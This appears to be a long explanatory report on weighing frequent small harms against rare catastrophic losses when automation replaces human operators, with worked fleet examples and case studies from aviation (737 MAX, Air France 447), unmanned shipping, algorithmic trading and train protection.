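# Comparing frequent small harms with catastrophic losses in autonomous and human-operated systems

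## Average harm and worst-case loss: the terms of the comparison

When a machine takes over work that people used to do, such as driving a car or flying an aircraft, both the average harm and the worst-case loss can change. The average harm is how many people die, or how much money firms lose, over a long run of ordinary operation. The worst-case loss is the largest loss that a single failure can cause. The two do not necessarily change in the same direction. Computers may prevent most everyday crashes because they do not drink or fall asleep, but if every vehicle runs the same software, one fault may make thousands of them fail within an hour.

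Anyone choosing between an autonomous system and the human-operated one it would replace needs to know both the average harm and the worst-case loss for each. Driverless cars provide the largest current data set, while aircraft, ships and electronic trading have longer histories. Much of the vocabulary for the comparison comes from nuclear engineering, railway safety and civil engineering, which have always included rare disasters in their calculations.

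### From a single number to a curve

Frequency is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity, measured in units such as miles, flights or years of operation. Severity is how much harm one event does, in deaths, injuries or money. Expected harm is the long-run average loss, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results.

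When a system's harm comes from rare, large losses, most years have less harm than the average, as on British railways. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, estimated that in 2017 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns had a mean frequency of 0.20 a year and killed an average of 0.81 people a year, or about four per accident. By the end of 2019, Britain had gone twelve calendar years without a fatal accident of this type, and the estimated frequency was still 0.17 a year.

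Many engineers equate risk with expected harm. *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in an online textbook from Delft University of Technology, gives "probability times consequences" as an often-used definition. It also gives a wider definition from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which defines risk as the answers to three questions about every scenario an analyst can think of: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The resulting list of possible losses and their probabilities is the loss distribution, and its tail is the part where the losses are very large and very unlikely. Kaplan and Garrick thought multiplying probability by consequence was misleading because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance.

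An exceedance curve shows the whole distribution of losses. For each size of loss, it plots the total probability of all losses at least that large. When losses are counted in deaths, engineers call the graph an F-N curve. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a companion chapter, describes a system with two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and another that kills 100 and has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one death in a year is therefore 0.011, and the curve stays at that value up to 10 deaths. It is 0.001 from 11 to 100 deaths and zero beyond 100.

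The area under the curve equals the expected number of deaths. Here that is ten steps at 0.011 plus ninety steps at 0.001, or 0.2 deaths a year. Each accident contributes 0.1 deaths a year, although one is ten times as deadly as the other. A reader who saw only the total could not tell whether it came from the small accident, the large one or both.

### Failures that come one at a time and failures that come together

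Two failures are independent when one does not change the chance of the other. For example, a driver who misjudges a bend in Ohio does not affect the chance of a crash in Texas. A shared failure, which engineers call a common-cause failure, occurs when one cause makes many units fail together.

Suppose two machines each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same day is 1 in a million. If one in ten of each machine's failures instead comes from a fault that strikes both at once, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundred times higher, even though each machine still fails at the same rate.

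The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects such events from American nuclear power plants. According to its *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), an event counts when at least two components fail, or have a defect that would make them fail on demand, within a period short enough to put the system's task in doubt. The failures must lie within the defined boundary of the component, and they must share a single cause and a "coupling mechanism", the feature that exposes all the components to that cause. The NRC sorts these mechanisms by quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment. All five have counterparts in a fleet of cars: a bad batch of sensors, one software version, one repair contractor, one set of operating rules, and one snowstorm. Driverless fleets have already had shared failures, mostly many cars stopping in the road at once.

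Ordinary crashes and shared failures also need different units of exposure. Every mile driven is a new chance of an ordinary crash, so evidence accumulates quickly in a large fleet. A faulty update sent to every car on the same night is one event, however many miles the cars drive. The natural unit for shared failures is the fleet-year, which counts one year of operating a whole fleet as a single trial.

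### Two fleets

The following invented example applies throughout. Two fleets each drive 500 million miles a year. The human-driven fleet has 5 deaths a year, all in separate crashes. The automated fleet has 1 such death a year and a 1% yearly chance of a shared failure that kills 100 people.

| | Human-driven fleet | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year in separate crashes | 5 | 1 |
| Yearly chance of a shared failure killing 100 | practically none | 1% |
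| Expected deaths a year | 5 | 1 + (0.01 × 100) = 2 |
| Expected deaths per 100 million miles | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average deaths over a century | 500 | 200 |

The automated fleet has much lower expected harm, but in about one year in a hundred it kills 100 or more people, which the human-driven fleet practically never does. If the human-driven fleet's crashes are independent, its yearly deaths follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, and the chance of 100 separate deaths in one year is on the order of 1 in 10^90.

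The exceedance curves for the two fleets' yearly deaths cross. In a given year, the human-driven fleet is more likely to reach any total up to 11 deaths, and the automated fleet is more likely to reach any total of 12 or more. Which fleet has the worse bad years therefore depends on how bad, or how rare, a year is being considered.

Automation prevents 4 deaths a year in separate crashes, but a shared failure would kill 100 people. The automated and human-driven fleets have the same average death toll when the yearly chance of a shared failure is 4 divided by 100, or 4%, which is the break-even probability. At that rate, a shared failure happens once every 25 years on average. Over 25 years, the human-driven fleet kills 125 people, and the automated fleet kills 25 in separate crashes and 100 in the shared failure. The break-even probability falls as the shared failure gets deadlier. If it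 killed 1,000 people, the break-even probability would be 0.4%, or one year in 250.

Five deaths a year is a frequency, while the 1% is a probability. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, which anyone can in principle count, and "probability" for a degree of belief, on a scale calibrated against something like drawing numbered coupons from a basket. Analysts may have to assign a probability to an event that has never happened. A lack of data does not excuse them from doing so, since on Kaplan and Garrick's account that is exactly when probability is needed.

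### What the example leaves out

Human-operated systems also have disasters, so treating the human-driven fleet as free of catastrophic losses is the most generous simplification in the comparison. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, a report for NASA, cited the capsize of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in 1987, the chemical release at Bhopal in 1984 and the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986 to show how vulnerable such systems are to human error. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, research for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, used accident data from 1967 to 2001 to draw F-N curves for rail, road and air. On the road, one coach driver's mistake can kill dozens of people.

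Including rare catastrophic losses on the human side makes the comparison more favourable to automation. If the human-driven fleet has a 1% yearly chance of a coach crash that kills 40, on top of its 5 separate deaths, its expected harm becomes 5.4 deaths, and the break-even probability for the automated fleet rises from 4% to 4.4%. The adjustment is small here but could be large where human operators already run ships or chemical plants. An analyst who omits it treats a kind of loss that already existed as if automation had introduced it.

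The other simplifications cut in various directions:

- The shared failure has only one size. Real ones would range from a few stalled cars to something much worse than 100 deaths, so the single step in the curve stands in for a long slope.
- Both fleets drive the same miles on the same roads. In practice the human benchmark, the rate of harm under human operation with which an analyst compares the automated system, takes a good deal of work to construct.
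- The chance of a shared failure stays at 1% every year. A real operator might repair the fault after a near miss, or double the fleet and so double the number of people exposed to the next one.
- A death counts the same whether it comes alone or with 99 others. Many people and some regulators reject this and treat one event with many deaths as worse than the same number of deaths in separate events, an attitude known as catastrophe aversion. For them the acceptable probability lies below 4%.

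Uncertainty about the inputs is also left out, and it matters most for the 1% estimate for the shared failure. Kaplan and Garrick argued that even a full curve is not enough and that analysts need a family of curves, one for each plausible set of inputs. If the experts' estimates for the shared failure range from 0.1% to 10%, the automated fleet's expected harm ranges from 1.1 to 11 deaths a year, and the human-driven fleet's 5 is near the middle of that range.

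### How much of the work the machine does

"Autonomous" covers a wide range of machines. For road vehicles, the usual scale of automation comes from the engineering society SAE International. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reported that Levels 1 and 2 are called "Driver Support Systems". A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed while a human driver supervises. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when the system asks. A Level 4 vehicle needs no such person within a defined set of conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle is not limited to set conditions. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), makes the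 same distinction between Level 2 and the levels above it.

The distinction between supervised and driverless cars matters because a supervised car's crash rate reflects both the software and the driver. If the driver catches nine software errors in ten, the software alone would do far worse than the record suggests. If the driver has stopped paying attention, the driver may have contributed less to the record than it suggests. Supervision also affects the worst-case loss. When a faulty update reaches a thousand supervised cars, a thousand people have at least a chance to brake. Driverless cars lack that defence, and any replacement, such as remote staff, may have to cover many cars at once. For these reasons, analysts separately count driverless miles, which are driven with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calls them rider-only miles. The automated fleet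 in the example has no drivers on board.

Other industries define automation differently. SAE International excludes warning devices from its scale of driving automation because they do none of the driving. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) counted them as automation and treated control and monitoring as separate dimensions, since either the pilot or a computer can fly while the other monitors. A claim that "automation" made an industry safer may therefore be based on alarms, machines that took over the controls, or both.

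### Four possible results

Expected harm and the worst case can each rise or fall, which makes four possible results. Wiener and Curry gave what looks like an example of both falling. After the US Congress made ground-proximity warnings compulsory in 1974, accidents in which aircraft struck terrain fell dramatically in the United States and worldwide. Such a crash can destroy a full airliner, so the device made a very large loss rarer and lowered the average harm, despite false alarms that pilots complained about.

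Expected harm can fall while the worst case grows, as in the two fleets. The reverse is also possible. If small driverless pods replaced coaches, they might crash more often and kill more people in total, but no single collision could kill fifty. Expected harm and the worst case can also both rise. If the automated fleet's chance of a shared failure were 6% instead of 1%, and its everyday driving were unchanged, its expected harm would be 7 deaths a year, compared with 5 for the human-operated fleet.

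Which of these holds for a given system is an empirical question that general views about machines or people do not settle. One such influential view comes from Earl Wiener, a professor of management science at the University of Miami who studied airline cockpits for NASA. He left a list of half-joking laws, which his former student Asaf Degani passed on after Wiener's death. Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws* (2013) printed the list. Law 19 is an early statement of the result in which the average improves and the worst case gets worse: "Digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors."

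Wiener had made the point more cautiously in print, writing in the 1993 report that computer-controlled flight "may invite large blunders" while removing the small errors of manual flying. He had watched a captain prepare a Boeing 767 for a flight from Atlanta to Miami. The route included a navigation point near Tampa called TEPEE. The captain typed TEEPE, which is a real point near Waco, Texas, and the computer accepted it. An autopilot holds a course more steadily than a tired pilot does, but it will hold a course to the wrong place if someone enters the wrong point. The crew saw the mistake at once because the map display, part of the same equipment that made the error possible, showed the route bending sharply west.

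Wiener also reported evidence against his own idea. In *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication*, Wiener, Chidester, Kanki and colleagues (1991) had volunteer airline crews fly a simulated mission in either the traditional DC-9-30 or the related but more automated MD-88. The severity of the crews' errors did not differ significantly between the two aircraft. The MD-88 crews did no better on any other measure, so the experiment does not support the "small errors" half of the law either. The result is evidence against the claim that automation makes typical errors worse, but it is weak evidence about rare errors, because a blunder that happens once in a hundred thousand flights will almost certainly not occur in a simulator session.

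Law 19 is about the errors of one crew in one cockpit. A mistyped waypoint endangers a single aircraft, and the crew can still correct it in flight. The 100 deaths in the two-fleet example, by contrast, require a fault that many vehicles share and nobody catches in time.

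## List what automation removes and what it adds: aircraft, ships and trading

To compare an automated system with the human-operated one it replaces, an analyst first lists the causes of harm that automation removes, such as drunk driving, and those it adds, such as a faulty software update. These lists show which probabilities the analyst needs to estimate later.

The causes of accidents that automation removes are easier to list than those it adds, because investigators have recorded human errors for decades. Listing the added causes is difficult partly because they include the loss of things that people did well. A pilot who works around a failed sensor, or a sailor who puts out a container fire, leaves little trace in accident statistics, but the automated system will still have to do that work.

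### Airliners and loss of control

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built passenger and cargo jets into four generations, each with more automation than the last.

| Generation | In service from | Main additions | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 |
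| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers between the pilot's controls and the wings and tail | 0.04 |

Each rate is a ten-year average, but the decades differ. Airbus shows a rate only while a generation makes more than a million flights a year, so the figure for generation 1 dates from about 1981 and the one for generation 2 from about 2008. Airbus acknowledges that training, regulation and safety culture improved over the same period, and their effect can't be separated from that of the aircraft using this table. Generations 3 and 4 are easier to compare because both figures cover the ten years to 2025. Generation 4's rate is about 70% lower. Some of that gap may still be due to differences between airlines, since only some can afford newer aircraft. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of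 generation 4 flights in 2025.

The main safety feature of generation 4 is flight-envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it flies safely. In an older aircraft, a pilot who pulls back too hard on the controls can stall the wing, so that it no longer produces enough lift. In a protected aircraft, the computer limits how far the nose rises to prevent a stall, however hard the pilot pulls.

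The rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91% lower for generation 4 jets, which have flight envelope protection, than for generation 3. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, generation 4 had no such accident in the last decade, and it has made more than 293 million flights since 1988. These crashes often kill everyone on board, so flight envelope protection seems to have made some of the largest losses in aviation rarer.

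Two of Airbus's choices about what to count make generation 4's accident rate look lower. The company puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, although a new piece of automation caused that aircraft's two fatal crashes. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Generation 4 made about 21 million flights in 2025. If it had made that many in each of the ten years, counting all three crashes against it would add 0.014 to its rate, bringing it to about 0.054. That is still far below generation 3's rate, so the finding about frequency holds.

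An accident rate gives each crash the same weight, regardless of how many people die. Those three crashes killed 606 people, while a cargo jet that ran off a runway in October 2025 killed two. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* cites findings from the airline association IATA that the accident rate improved to 1.32 per million flights that year, but deaths rose to 394, largely because of two crashes.

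### Software that acts on a false reading

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

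MCAS relied on only one of these sensors, although the aircraft had two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on the control column, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds, as *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* explains. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then made it much more aggressive when adapting it to low-speed flight. In JATR (2019), an international panel of aviation regulators questions whether poor communication led engineers to miss the consequences of this change.

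On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a refurbished sensor whose readings were off by 21 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again acted on a false reading, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. According to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), the crashes killed 189 and 157 people, 346 in total.

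Boeing had counted on pilots as the backup without telling them that MCAS existed. It also had evidence that pilots could respond too slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds.

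Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated the risk. It had already ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond when the stabiliser moved on its own. Its analysis, dated 3 December 2018, assumed that:

- one crew in 100 would still fail to respond correctly
- the worldwide fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft
- the fleet would fly for 30 years
- a crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground.

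The analysis predicted that without a software change there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, or about one crash every two years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. When that decision was criticized, Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis was consistent with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process.

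The decision makes some sense if the inputs are right. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Between the analysis and the second crash, at most 387 aircraft flew for 97 days, or about 100 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash in that time was around 1%, or perhaps twice that if the fleet took many years to reach full size. Since a second crash did happen, either the FAA was very unlucky or an input was wrong.

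The figure for crews is the most likely source of the error. Three crews are known to have faced MCAS acting on a false reading. Two of them crashed, and the third, which flew the same Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash, landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of two or more failures among three crews is about 3 in 10,000. Other crews may have recovered without anyone reporting it, but at that failure rate, two crashes would be expected only from about 200 activations.

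The FAA (2022) later listed the safety issues it had to resolve before the aircraft could return to service, including the single sensor, the repeated commands, how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, and the crew's ability to recognise the problem and respond. The first three are features of the machine, but the safety case also depended on the assumption that the crew would recognise the problem and respond.

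### Handover to an unprepared crew

MCAS did too much, but automation can also do harm by stopping. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed, the autopilot disconnected and the computers turned off the flight-envelope protection against stalling.

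The probes recovered within about a minute. By then one of the co-pilots had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

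The blocked probes disabled both the autopilot and the stall protection at the moment when human error was most likely. Because losing the protection and mishandling the aircraft were not independent failures, multiplying their probabilities would badly underestimate the risk.

Airbus's count of no fatal loss-of-control accidents in generation 4 aircraft depends on the period chosen, which is the ten years to 2025. It excludes the earlier crashes of Air France 447 and AirAsia Flight 8501. The AirAsia aircraft, an Airbus A320, also lost its protection before it stalled and crashed in December 2014, killing 162 people.

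Pilots now get less practice at flying by hand. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use* (2016) describes how pilots have shifted from flying the aircraft to monitoring its systems for most of the flight. In a report published by the FAA, a working group of regulators and industry reviewed 26 accidents involving the systems pilots use to manage an aircraft's path. Investigators had identified errors in manual flying as a factor in over 60% of them. In over half, the pilots were "out of the control loop", meaning they were not ready to take over when they had to.

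Those percentages do not apply to all accidents, since the group selected cases in which these systems mattered. Almost all those it interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual flying skill, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines usually do not measure that skill. The FAA report does cite a 1995 study by Veillette and colleagues, which found significant differences in manual control between pilots of more and less automated aircraft, particularly in abnormal situations.

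### The corrections nobody counts

Crews also manage problems on flights that end safely, so handover accidents alone can make the human pilot look like the weak part of the system. The same working group had data from trained observers who sat in the cockpit on 9,155 ordinary flights around the world. Crews had to manage a threat from an aircraft malfunction on 20% of these flights, and bad weather was a threat on almost 60%. Only about one flight in ten followed the plan that the crew first entered into the computer.

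Most of these malfunctions were minor, and many would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. Still, airliners made about 35 million flights in 2025, so a rate of 20% would mean 7 million flights with a malfunction for the crew to manage. If only one in 100,000 of these flights would have ended in a fatal crash without a crew, that would be 70 fatal crashes a year, compared with the three fatal accidents Airbus counted in 2025.

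The one in 100,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Anyone who proposes to remove pilots needs to estimate it, but cannot do so from accident reports. Some of the malfunctions have checklists that a computer could follow. The harder cases are those for which the designers planned no procedure. According to the FAA report, some manufacturers and airlines feared that such cases were becoming more common as aircraft systems grew more interconnected.

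### Ships with nobody aboard to fight the fire

A ship's crew both causes accidents and limits the damage afterwards. Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, assessed these roles separately using 100 investigation reports on accidents from around the world, most of them involving cargo ships. For each accident, they asked whether it would have been more or less likely on an unmanned ship and, if it had still happened, whether the outcome would have been better or worse.

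To assess likelihood, the researchers sorted the causes of each accident into 21 categories and judged whether an unmanned ship would be more or less vulnerable to each. They judged that the outcome would have been worse without a crew if, for example, sailors had entered closed spaces, operated equipment by hand or rescued people from another ship. They judged that it would have been milder if crew members had died, been seriously hurt or hindered the response.

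| Type of accident | Cases | Less likely if unmanned | No difference | More likely if unmanned | Worse outcome if unmanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 7 | 2 | 18 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 16 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
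| All | 100 | 47 | 37 | 16 | 51 |

Some counts in the last column follow from the paper's case descriptions, because the paper does not give an explicit verdict for every group.

Unmanned ships would avoid many groundings and collisions, which often happen because an officer is distracted or keeps a poor lookout. Fires would be about as frequent as on crewed ships, but two-thirds of them would do more damage. Of the 11 losses of stability, structure or buoyancy, the researchers expected no difference in five, usually because nobody could have done anything, and a milder outcome in four, because no crew would have been there to die. These cases do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that structural failures, like fires, would have much larger consequences on unmanned ships.

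The fire on the container ship Charlotte Maersk in July 2010 shows what containment involves. Three hours after the ship left a Malaysian port, a chemical in one container heated up in the sun and exploded. The crew rigged hoses, cooled the most vital spots, released carbon dioxide into the holds below and opened containers to put out the fires inside. Controlling the fire took 24 hours, and firefighters stayed aboard for another 13 days. The ship lost about 160 containers but reached its destination, and only one crew member was hurt. Wróbel and his colleagues thought it nearly impossible to fight such a fire by remote control. An automatic system would have to reach every part of the ship, including the inside of closed containers.

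The counts are best read as informed guesses. The researchers assumed that the control system would properly handle most normal operating conditions, so part of the fall in collisions follows from that assumption. But they also acknowledged that their criteria made "worse" easier to assign than "milder". They considered only about 30% of their results to have low uncertainty.

The sample also understates the benefit, because groundings and collisions made up 52% of it but 73% of accidents worldwide. Reweighting the table to match the worldwide figure raises the share of accidents that would be less likely on unmanned ships from 47% to about 60%, and lowers the share that would be more likely from 16% to about 12%.

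A more basic objection is that accident reports omit the accidents that crews prevented. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that data on near misses are not publicly available. If unmanned ships avoided all 47 of the "less likely" accidents but had 47 new ones that a crew would have prevented, they would be no safer overall. Observers on ordinary flights have provided at least a rough idea of how much crews correct, but there is no comparable public record for ships.

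A newer estimate of the benefit in money comes from *Quantification of the risk reduction potential of autonomous navigation* (de Vos, Pruyn and Hekkenberg, 2022). The researchers used serious accidents to cargo ships from 2000 to 2018 to estimate that collisions, groundings and impacts with other objects cost €1.5 billion to €2.5 billion a year, or €45,000 to €75,000 per ship. The figure includes lost ships, cargo and lives, as well as repairs and clean-up. Several of the assumptions probably make it too high. For example, the researchers counted all the cargo in and above a damaged hold as lost.

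Autonomous navigation could save at most €75,000 per ship per year, and only if it prevented every such accident. If removing the people who fight fires and repair pipes adds more than that in damage, unmanned ships do more harm than good on this measure. A shipowner can avoid the extra damage and keep most of the benefit by letting a computer navigate with some crew aboard, although the savings on wages would be smaller.

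### Trading at machine speed

The crew of a burning ship has hours to act, but automation in financial markets can leave people without even minutes. It also lowers trading costs for ordinary investors. Everyone who trades pays the spread, which is the difference between the price at which a dealer buys shares and the slightly higher price at which the dealer sells them.

*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) measured how algorithmic trading affected the spread between buying and selling prices, which is a cost to investors. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange began to update its published prices automatically, which made algorithmic trading easier. It introduced the change for a few large stocks in January and reached the last stocks in May. The study compared stocks that already had the new system with those still waiting for it, to separate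 the system's effect from other changes in the market. More algorithmic trading narrowed the spreads of large stocks, but the study found no clear benefit for small ones.

Investors in the United States traded roughly 8 billion shares a day in 2010, so even a saving of a tenth of a cent per share would be worth about $2 billion a year. Dealers would otherwise have earned much of that money, so the saving is partly a transfer and not a reduction in harm to society as a whole.

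Two episodes show what automation added. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

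High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster, although there were hardly any real buyers. The sale took about 20 minutes, while a comparable earlier sale had taken more than five hours.

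The fall spread to individual shares as other firms' systems paused or withdrew. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from their level moments before, some at a penny a share. The original cause remains in dispute. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the same futures market, including on that day. Whatever started the fall, the programs made it much deeper by reacting to one another.

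Engineers call a system like this tightly coupled because a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with no slack in between. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the term well known in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The faster such a system runs, the more harm accumulates before a person can intervene, and tight coupling spreads that harm further. Human dealers also copied one another, but a panic on a trading floor took hours to develop.

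The failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, mainly shows the effect of speed. On 1 August 2012, the firm started using new software to send its orders to the exchanges, but a technician had not installed it on one of the eight servers. On that server, the new orders activated an old, unused function that kept sending orders because it did not register when they had been filled.

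According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and needed other investors to rescue it within days. If staff had stopped the system after five minutes, and the losses had built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $50 million.

Automated emails about an error reached Knight staff before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to stop the problem. They guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. Human errors started the disaster and made it worse, but a clerk who misread a form could not have made 4 million trades in one morning.

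### What circuit breakers changed

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move too far. During the flash crash, one on the Chicago futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover after trading resumed. The pause gave buyers, human and automated, time to return. The breakers for the whole stock market did not trip because they required a fall of 10%.

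In June 2010, US regulators began adding circuit breakers for individual stocks. At first, these paused trading in a large stock for five minutes whenever its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013, regulators replaced them with price bands that block trades too far from the recent average, and lowered the first threshold for market-wide halts to 7%. The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic began. Prices still fell a long way, which breakers should allow when the news is bad.

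Circuit breakers were already in place when Knight failed, but the firm's errors were spread across so many stocks that most prices moved too little to trip them. Breakers protect the market from a sudden fall in price. To protect itself from its own software, a firm needs limits on its own orders, such as a maximum total position. The SEC already required such controls and fined Knight $12 million for not having adequate ones.

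Trading halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts interrupted trading in 471 stocks and funds. Traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it owns could not tell what those shares were worth, and some funds' prices fell much further than the value of their holdings.

Markets run largely by people also crashed. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 11% on each of two consecutive days in October 1929. It fell by 22.6% on 19 October 1987, when selling programs contributed but people still handled most trades. The flash crash was smaller than either, and the index ended that day only about 3% down. These crashes are not evidence that computers have raised the largest possible loss for the market as a whole, but a single firm can now ruin itself in less than an hour by installing software incorrectly.

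### Train protection: lower frequency and a smaller worst case

A fast train needs a mile or more to stop, so a driver who misses a red signal usually can't brake in time after seeing another train. At Harrow and Wealdstone in 1952, an express ran past a red signal into a standing train, a third train hit the wreckage, and 112 people died.

Automatic train protection removes this cause. A computer on the train receives data from trackside equipment on how far ahead the line is clear. The computer calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it. Britain installed a simpler version, the Train Protection and Warning System, which applies the brakes when a train passes a red signal and, at many signals, when it approaches too fast.

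From 1989 to 1999, at least seven collisions on the British main line followed a missed red signal. They killed at least 55 people, 31 of them at Ladbroke Grove in London. The railway finished installing the system at the end of 2003, and over the next 16 years no collision of this kind killed anyone. At the earlier rate, about ten would have. Better driver training and stronger trains may have helped, but chance can hardly explain the difference. The system made fatal collisions of this kind less frequent, and these had included some of the deadliest rail accidents.

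Train protection added little new risk because a stopped train is normally safe, so designers can make most equipment faults apply the brakes. The computer also has one narrow task, and the driver still does the rest. These reasons do not apply everywhere. An airliner cannot stop in the air, and stopping a ship does not put out a fire on board. A driverless car can stop, but a whole fleet stopping at once can block the streets.

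Even this case has exceptions. In Washington in 2009, a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stationary metro train, so the automatic controls treated the line as clear. The train behind crashed into it, killing nine people. In October 2024, a train in Wales slid past its stopping point because the rails were too slippery for its brakes to grip, which no protection system can correct. It hit another train, and one passenger died.

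### A checklist of mechanisms

The questions below apply to any system in which machines take over from people. The analyst should also answer them for the human-operated system, since people too act on false information and copy one another's mistakes. Where no evidence exists, the analyst should keep the row and write "unknown", because readers can easily mistake an empty row for a probability of zero.

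| Mechanism | What to find out | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer lapses | What share of recorded accidents began with fatigue, distraction or drink? | Lowers frequency |
| Limits on dangerous actions | Which actions can the machine block, and how large were the losses they caused? | Lowers frequency, and can make the largest losses rarer |
| Fewer people exposed | Who is no longer on board, and who is still nearby? | Lowers deaths per event, but not damage to property |
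| Action on false data | How many sensors must agree before the machine acts, and how far can it go? | Adds a new cause, often with severe results |
| Handover | In what conditions does the machine give up, how long does the person have, and when did that person last practise? | Raises severity when conditions are already bad |
| Lost corrections | How often do people fix malfunctions during ordinary operation? | Raises frequency by an amount missing from accident reports |
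| Lost containment | Who puts out the fire, closes the valve or rescues survivors? | Raises severity |
| Speed | How much harm builds up each minute, and how many minutes pass before someone stops it? | Raises severity |
| Coupling | Which other machines react to this one, or run the same software? | Turns single failures into widespread ones |
| Safe stopping | Is there a safe state, and can something independent of the faulty part trigger it? | Lowers severity if the answer to both is yes |

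## Choose the harm, the exposure and the human benchmark

After listing the causes of harm that automation removes and adds, an analyst measures how often harm happens under each system. For everyday harm, the analyst compares two rates, each the number of harmful events divided by the amount of exposure. Most disputes about published rates concern what was counted. From the same crash reports, an analyst could conclude that Waymo's driverless cars crash 83% more often than human drivers or 88% less often, depending only on which contacts count as crashes.

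### Which events count

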